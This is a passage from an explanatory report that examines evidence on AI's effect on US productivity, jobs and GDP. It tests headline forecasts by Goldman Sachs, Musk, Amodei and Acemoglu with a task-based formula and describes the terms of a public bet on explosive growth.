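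History is more useful for judging the reasons behind a forecast. None of the three technologies had a large national effect within a few years, which is a good reason to doubt that AI will. They are weaker evidence against a large effect eventually, because none of them could do much of the thinking in office work or research.

### US productivity since 2019

US labor productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026. Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) calls this the strongest increase in six years. An annual rate assumes the quarter's growth continues for a year, so the actual rise over the three months was about 1.2%. Productivity was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, close to its average annual growth since the end of 2019.

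In the same release, productivity rose by 5.0% over the year at corporations outside finance and fell by 0.1% in manufacturing. A writer could cite the first figure to argue that AI is transforming the economy, or the second to argue that it is doing nothing.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't estimate how much of this growth comes from AI, but Bank of America's economists put the effect so far at 0.1%. As of March 2026, Goldman Sachs had found no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity across the economy.

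The total alone can't show how much AI has added to growth, because nobody knows what growth would have been without it. Suppose underlying growth had stayed at 1.5% a year, as in 2007–2019, and AI had added 1.5 points a year from the start of 2023. Average growth since the end of 2019 would then be 2.3%, which is what the bureau reports. But it would also be 2.3% if AI had added nothing and underlying growth had returned to roughly its long-run rate.

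Growth over the past year counts against the first explanation, which would require growth of about 3%. The timing does too, since few firms used AI for much of their work in 2023. Neither point rules out a smaller effect.

Forecasters have long found the underlying rate hard to predict. In 2013, Byrne and colleagues projected growth of 1.8% a year, but setting all their inputs to the low or high end gave a range of 0.9% to 2.8%. That range is wider than the boost Goldman Sachs expects from AI.

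The labor share has also fallen, reaching 52.7% of business output in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Economists would expect a fall if AI were replacing workers, but AI can't be the whole explanation, because Crafts and Woltjer described a rapid rise in capital's share before ChatGPT existed.

### Data centers and GDP

AI already affects GDP through construction, whether or not it makes anyone more productive. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026), compared with about $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*, 2026).

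The increase of $330 billion equals about 1.1% of US GDP, but its contribution to US growth must be well below that. These companies build abroad as well as in the US, and they buy things unrelated to AI. Much of the equipment is imported, and imports don't count toward GDP. If a company spends $100 million on a data center in Texas, including $60 million on imported chips, US GDP rises by $40 million.

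This spending adds to growth only while it keeps rising. If the four companies spent another $740 billion in 2027, GDP would still include the domestic part, but the contribution to growth would be zero, or negative if they spent less.

A construction worker doesn't produce more per hour just because the building will hold AI chips. Data centers raise productivity later, if people use them to get more done. Even then, part of the rise in output per hour is the return on an expensive investment, and TFP rises only if the gain is larger than that return. Spending on data centers is a cost of AI, so the building boom isn't evidence for a productivity forecast.

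### Jobs and hiring

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) used Danish administrative records to study what happened to workers after chatbots arrived. Agyekum reports that they found only small effects on earnings and hours, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that the effects were below 1%. This is strong evidence against large early job losses in Denmark. It is weaker evidence about productivity, since a worker can finish sooner without earning more or working fewer hours. The study also predates companies' use of the AI agents of 2026.

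US studies have found larger effects on young workers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that American companies that adopted AI reduced their hiring of people aged 22 to 25 by 13%, and that graduates of mid-tier universities were affected most. On online freelance platforms, demand for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50%. According to Cunningham, the Penn Wharton Budget Model found a much smaller change in the whole job market, with employment in jobs that AI could do completely falling by 0.75% after 2021.

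The newest evidence is a report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios described in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). The US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and AI is a possible cause, according to the report.

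The decline began five months after ChatGPT's release, which is too early for AI to have caused much of it. Interest rates had risen sharply, and many technology companies had overhired during the pandemic. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) points to the same timing problem. AI may now explain a growing part of the gap, but there are other causes, and a comparison with a pre-pandemic trend can't separate its effect from theirs.

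Even if AI accounted for all 1.5 million jobs, about 1% of US employment, the effect on productivity would be moderate. If AI did all the work in those jobs and output stayed the same, output per worker would be about 1% higher, or roughly 0.3 points a year since April 2023. The gain would be somewhat larger because those jobs pay more than average. So graduates looking for office jobs could have a painful few years even if economic growth matched a fairly ordinary forecast.

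### Which forecasts the data can test

Small effects take a long time to show up in national statistics. Suppose productivity growth without AI averages a known rate but varies from year to year with a standard deviation of one percentage point. To be detected reliably, an effect should be at least twice the margin of error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of years.

| AI's effect on growth | Years of data needed |
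|---|---|
| 0.1 points a year | 400 |
| 0.5 points a year | 16 |
| 1.5 points a year | 2 |
| 3 points a year | Less than 1 |

These are best cases, because the underlying rate is unknown in practice. Revisions make detection even harder. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reported preliminary growth of 2.1% for the year to the third quarter of 2026, and the bureau raised that figure to 2.4% in December. This 0.3-point revision is larger than the 0.2 points that the Penn Wharton Budget Model projects AI will add in its best year.

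National data therefore can't test Acemoglu's forecast or distinguish it from Penn Wharton's or the lower half of McKinsey's range. They could eventually prove Acemoglu wrong if growth rose far above 2.4% and researchers could trace the rise to AI.

The data do provide evidence against claims that a large boost began as soon as ChatGPT appeared, including the press version of Goldman Sachs's forecast. They don't contradict the forecast itself, because its boost starts only after widespread adoption. Anthropic's estimate of 1.8 points a year would also look too high if the gains arrived evenly from 2025, but the company spread them over ten years only to calculate an annual average, and they could come late in the decade.

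Similarly, ordinary growth in 2026 fits all three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, because the paths in their model hardly differ before 2028. The MIT Stone Center converts the scenarios' TFP gains to annual averages of 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points. The highest figure is an average over the whole period, so growth below it in 2026 doesn't rule out the extreme scenario.

Current data also can't test forecasts of double-digit growth in the 2030s. Business output grew by 2.6% over the past year, which gives no sign that explosive growth has begun, but most people who expect it don't expect it to have begun yet. The scenarios for 2030 will be much easier to check, because GDP growth in their last year ranges from 2.4% to 15.4%, a difference that should be visible even in preliminary figures.

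## Testing a headline forecast step by step

A pocket calculator is enough to test most claims about AI and growth. The test has seven steps:

1. Find the original statement and its conditions, including when its forecast period begins.
2. Convert the figure to percentage points a year of one quantity, such as TFP.
3. Work out how large the economy would be at the end of the period.
4. Solve the task formula backward to find the inputs the claim needs.
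5. Compare those inputs with measured values, and the result with past technologies.
6. Name the forces outside the formula that could rescue the claim or sink it.
7. Say what data would count against it, and by when.

The second step is easy to get wrong if you don't know the period the forecast covers. A TFP gain of 6.8% is about 0.7 percentage points a year over ten years but 1.1 points a year over six. This is why the MIT Stone Center's online calculator has a separate dial for the period.

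### Solving the formula backward

In the task formula, exposure times the feasible share gives the share of all work that people do with AI, provided firms use it wherever it pays. Rearranging the formula gives the share a claim needs:

share of work done with AI = TFP gain ÷ (saving × labor share)

For example, a TFP gain of 3% with a saving of 0.5 and a labor share of 0.6 requires AI to take on 10% of all work. The table shows what share of all US work would have to move to AI for three well-known claims to come true. It measures savings in logarithms, the more generous method, because high claims should be tested on generous terms.

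| Time saved (logarithm) | Goldman Sachs: 1.5 points a year for ten years | Musk: 2 extra points in one year | 10% growth for ten years | 15% growth for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% (0.31) | 48% | 11% | 240% | 381% |
| 39% (0.50) | 30% | 7% | 151% | 240% |
| 55% (0.80) | 19% | 4% | 94% | 150% |
| 80% (1.61) | 9% | 2% | 47% | 75% |

Values above 100% are impossible. Savings of 25% to 40% on whole tasks best fit the trials and field studies, so the first two rows matter most.

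### Goldman Sachs: 1.5 points a year

The bank's figure is for US labor productivity growth over the ten years after about half of businesses have adopted generative AI. At that rate, output per hour would end the decade about 16% higher than without AI. Multiplying the annual figure by a labor share of 0.6 gives 0.9 points a year of TFP growth, or 9% over the decade.

Hatzius and colleagues estimated that AI could automate a quarter of US work. If firms used it for all of that work, a 9% gain would require a time saving of 45%, a little above the measured range. Assuming weaker or stronger AI, they put the exposed share at about 15% or 35%, which would require savings of 63% and 35% respectively.

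Joseph Briggs estimates that 2.4 points of the bank's total TFP gain of 9.2% come from new jobs and tasks, which the formula leaves out. The formula then has to account for only 6.8%, and a 36% saving on a quarter of all work would be enough.

So the weak point is the assumption that firms will use AI for everything it can do, rather than the size of the saving. If they used it for only half of the exposed work, the required saving would rise to 60%, even with the bank's allowance for new jobs and tasks. Savings may also be smaller outside experiments. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, points out that many studies tell participants to use the tool and train them to do so, which an ordinary employer may not do.

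1.5 points is as much as computers contributed to growth in their best decade, and about twice the amount by which they sped it up. That would be a large effect, but not an outlandish one for a technology that can do office work.

The bank calculates that the boost would be only a third as large if the gains took 30 years to arrive. Professional forecasters seem to expect a boost of about that smaller size. Their median forecast for productivity growth over the next ten years rose from 1.3% in 2023 to 1.8% in early 2026, according to Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026). Even if AI explained that whole half-point increase, its effect would be a third of what the bank predicted. The forecasters lowered their outlook in the first survey after ChatGPT's release and began raising it only a year later.

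The bank's ten-year period begins once more than half of US businesses use AI. The Census Bureau puts the share at about a quarter, so the period has not started. When it does, the bank's estimate implies that productivity will grow by more than 3% a year. If growth still averaged about 2% over the first five years, that would be strong evidence against the estimate. The bank's more recent forecast of 0.4 points by 2034 has a fixed date but is much harder to check.

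### Musk: 4% growth in 2027

According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year, well above consensus* (2026), Musk guessed that AI would double US growth to about 4% in 2027, then guessed twelve days later that 2027 growth would be more than 50% higher than in 2026, "so >3.3%". Growth of 4% would satisfy both posts, but the later one requires growth to rise by only about 1.1 percentage points and doesn't mention AI.

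Two extra percentage points of growth would add about $600 billion to output in one year. Other investment would have little time to follow, so nearly all of the gain would have to come from TFP. If the labor share is 0.6 and AI cuts the time a task takes by 39% (a logarithmic saving of 0.5), then 0.02 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6), or about 7%, of all US work would have to move to AI during 2027. Work that people already do with AI doesn't count toward the 7% unless the savings on it grow, because its current effect is already in the 2% baseline.

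Korinek and colleagues assume that AI was doing 1.4% of all work in mid-2026. If that share grew at a constant rate to reach the 30% in their extreme scenario by 2030, it would rise from about 2.2% to 5.2% during 2027. This increase of three percentage points is less than half of what Musk's first guess requires. His second guess requires 3.7 points, still slightly more than the extreme scenario.

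The claim could still hold if AI saved much more time. If it saved 80%, as in Anthropic's first estimate, only 2% of all work would have to move to AI. But the saving would have to be that large even after counting the time spent checking and correcting the results, and customers would have to want about five times as much of the work. The people whose time AI freed would also need to find other useful work within the year.

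#### The investment boom

Growth could also reach 4% because companies spend more on data centers. Musk didn't say whether he was counting that spending, although 24/7 Wall St. took his first post to mean that AI adoption was close to critical mass.

AI-related capital spending contributed 1.39 percentage points to US growth over the four quarters through September 2026, according to a Business Today report cited by EconoTimes. That is surprisingly large, because the planned increase in spending by the four biggest companies in 2026 equals only 1.1% of GDP, and much of it goes abroad. The 1.39-point figure probably covers many more companies or includes imported equipment.

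Even if the 1.39 points are taken at face value, a continued boom wouldn't raise growth to 4%, because those points are already part of the current rate of about 2%. If spending rose by the same amount again in 2027, it would contribute about as much as before, and growth would stay at about 2%. To raise growth by two points on its own, the boom would have to contribute about 3.4 points, which means spending roughly $1 trillion more in 2027 than in 2026, before subtracting imports.

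A milder version is easier to believe. EconoTimes reports that Gad Levanon expects a second boom in the development of products that use this AI capacity, and forecasts average growth of 3% to 4% through 2031 if there is no recession. Under that forecast, a year of 4% growth would not be unusual.

Growth below 3% in the official figures in early 2028 will count against both of Musk's posts. If growth reached 4%, the next step would be to check output per hour. If output per hour were still rising by about 2%, the cause would more likely be construction or more people working than AI doing 7% of the country's work.

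### Growth of 10% to 15% a year

Dario Amodei's range is 10% to 15% growth a year. Subtracting ordinary growth of 2% leaves 8 to 13 percentage points a year for AI. After ten years, the economy would be 2.6 times its starting size at 10% growth and four times at 15%, compared with about 1.2 times at 2%.

No plausible inputs to the task formula produce this forecast. With a saving of 39%, AI would need to do 150% of all work to reach even the bottom of the range, which is impossible. With the 55% saving from the extreme scenario, it would still need to do 94% of all work.

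An 80% saving lowers the requirement for 10% growth to 47% of all work, but the logarithmic formula behind that figure is valid only if people buy five times as much of whatever AI does. If they instead wanted more of everything in the same proportions, the economy would need 38% less labor for the same output and could produce about 60% more. That would add less than five percentage points to annual growth, for a total of about 7%.

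The growth also would not last. The formula measures a level effect, so another decade at 10% would require another 47% of all work to move to AI at the same saving. That would bring the total to 94%, leaving almost no work to move in a third decade. A single year in this range is easier to reach, as in the extreme scenario, because a lot of automation and investment can happen in a short period.

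Sustained growth at these rates therefore depends on conditions outside the formula. AI would have to do nearly all work, including physical work, and probably automate research as well. Even Japan's catch-up growth after 1950 was slower, with output per hour rising 7.1% a year.

Because of these forces, Epoch AI thinks explosive growth is possible in more scenarios than it once believed. It ran a second version of its GATE model with cautious investors, obstacles to workers changing jobs, and wider benefits from AI development. It also fairly points out that skeptics can add bottlenecks to a model until it produces the result they want. Optimists can do the same by leaving bottlenecks out, so the model's results mostly show what would follow if automation went that far.

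Data on how much work AI is doing could count against the claim before growth figures do. The extreme path requires AI to be doing about 5% of all work by January 2028 and 12% by January 2029. If AI's share were still below 5% at the end of 2028, double-digit growth around 2030 would be very unlikely.

Interest rates are another early sign, because people who expect to be far richer soon have less reason to save. In textbook models, each extra point of expected growth raises real interest rates by about a point or more. Econbrowser reports that the long-run real rate implied by professional forecasts has risen only from about 1.0% to 1.7%. These forecasters don't expect what Amodei describes, though he could still be right. He gave no date, so no result in any particular year could refute him.

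### Acemoglu: 0.66% over ten years

Low forecasts need the same test. Acemoglu's TFP gain of 0.66% corresponds to a 1.16% gain in GDP, which would make a $30 trillion economy about $350 billion larger. The next table changes one input at a time, but this time it expresses savings as plain percentages, a choice that favors a low estimate.

| Input replaced | Acemoglu's value | Later value | TFP gain over ten years |
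|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.66% |
| Exposure | 20% | 40% | 1.3% |
| Feasible share | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Task-level saving | 27% | 36% | 0.89% |
| Labor share | 53.5% | 60% | 0.75% |
| All four | – | – | 4.3% |

The 40% is the share of GDP that the Penn Wharton Budget Model counts as exposed. The 50% comes from Aghion and Bunel, and the last two values come from the substantial scenario by Korinek and colleagues. No single change raises the estimate above 1.5%, but together they raise it to more than six times its original size, equivalent to about 0.7 percentage points of GDP growth a year.

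The 4.3% is not the corrected answer, because a broader measure of exposure adds tasks for which AI is less often cost-effective. Penn Wharton keeps the 23%. Using that figure with the other three later values gives a gain of 2.0%, about three times Acemoglu's.

Solving backward casts more doubt on his forecast. With a saving of 36% and a labor share of 60%, a TFP gain of 0.66% needs AI to do just 3.1% of all work by the end of the decade. If Korinek and colleagues are right that AI was doing 1.4% in mid-2026, it is already almost halfway to that level. It would pass 3.1% in late 2027 on the way to their substantial scenario, and in early 2029 on the way to their modest one.

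Acemoglu could still be right if AI saves much less time in ordinary workplaces than in trials, or if people use the time they save for things that don't raise output. National productivity figures can't settle this, but better measurements of AI use could. Suppose that by 2030 surveys show people doing more than 6% of all work with AI, and trials still show savings above 18%. The gain would then exceed his estimate of 0.66%, unless the saved time wasn't being used productively.

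### Reporting a range

All of these inputs are uncertain, so a single number is too precise. A better way is to give each input several possible values, multiply every combination, and report the spread of the results.

Suppose the labor share is 60% and each of the other inputs has three equally likely values:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Share of exposed work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
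| Time saved | 20% | 35% | 50% |

The 27 combinations give a median TFP gain of 2.4% over ten years and a mean of 2.9%. The results range from 0.5% to 9%, so the largest is much further from the median than the smallest is. Sixteen of the 27 results are below the mean.

This happens even though the values for each input are evenly spaced, because multiplying them spreads out the high results more than the low ones. Three high values compound, while three low ones can only bring the result closer to zero. The mean is therefore usually higher than the median, and forecasters can defend reporting either if they say which one it is.

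The two best-known estimates are at opposite ends of the range in this example. The largest of the 27 results is 9%, which is what Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points requires, and only one result is smaller than Acemoglu's 0.66%. The inputs are illustrative, so this doesn't prove either estimate wrong. But a reader who saw only the 9% couldn't tell that it requires every input to be high, or that it is almost four times the median.

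The example also assumes that the inputs vary independently, but better AI would probably raise all three at once. If they always moved together, there would be three possible results (0.5%, 2.9% and 9%), and the mean would rise to 4.1%. Inputs can also move in opposite directions, as when a broader definition of exposure brings in tasks where AI saves less time. Anyone who runs this kind of simulation should say how the inputs are linked, since that can matter as much as their values.

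A forecaster could sum up the example in a duller but much more honest headline: "The median gain is 2.4% over ten years, and all but the highest and lowest results fall between 0.8% and 6.3%."

### A bet with exact terms

A public bet makes a claim testable because both sides must agree in advance on what would prove them wrong. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a bet that five people agreed to on X in August 2026.

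| Term | What they agreed |
|---|---|
| Fast growth wins if | Real US GDP per person in any quarter through the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak |
| Previous peak | The highest quarterly figure up to one year before |
| Source | The Bureau of Economic Analysis series A939RX |
| For fast growth | William MacAskill ($10,000), Samuel Albanie ($25,000), Tom Cohen ($25,000) |
| Against | Benjamin Moll ($40,000), Andrew Ho ($200,000) |
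| Odds | Four to one, which implies a 20% chance of fast growth |
| Settlement | As soon as the official data show a qualifying quarter, or otherwise in early 2034 |
| Close calls | Between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bureau's third estimate decides |
| Inflation | Payments rise with consumer prices from August 2026 |

More people seem to have joined the bet since then. EconoTimes reported in November that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was also betting on fast growth and the economist Robin Hanson was betting against it. It also reported that Moll was now risking $80,000 to win $20,000.

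Measuring from the previous peak stops a recovery from counting as a boom. If output per person fell from 100 to 90 in a recession and then rose to 104 within a year, it would have grown by more than 15% from the bottom but would be only 4% above the old peak. The bettors also agreed to count only humans in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems.

The threshold is so high that even the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues could narrowly miss it. GDP in that scenario grows by 15.4% in the year to the start of 2030, but if the population grew by half a percent, output per person would rise by 14.8%. Moll would win the bet whether growth was 3% or 12%, so a set of smaller bets at 4%, 6% and 10% would better test the forecasts most people argue over.

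The 20% is also not quite anyone's estimate of the probability. Moll and Ho presumably think the chance is lower, and the others presumably think it is higher, but perhaps still well below half. If growth is explosive, most people might be much richer, so money would be worth less to the winners even after adjusting the payments for inflation. Someone betting on fast growth for the money should therefore want better than a 20% chance. This matters less for MacAskill because his winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. There is also no escrow, so everyone is relying on the losers to pay in a very different economy.
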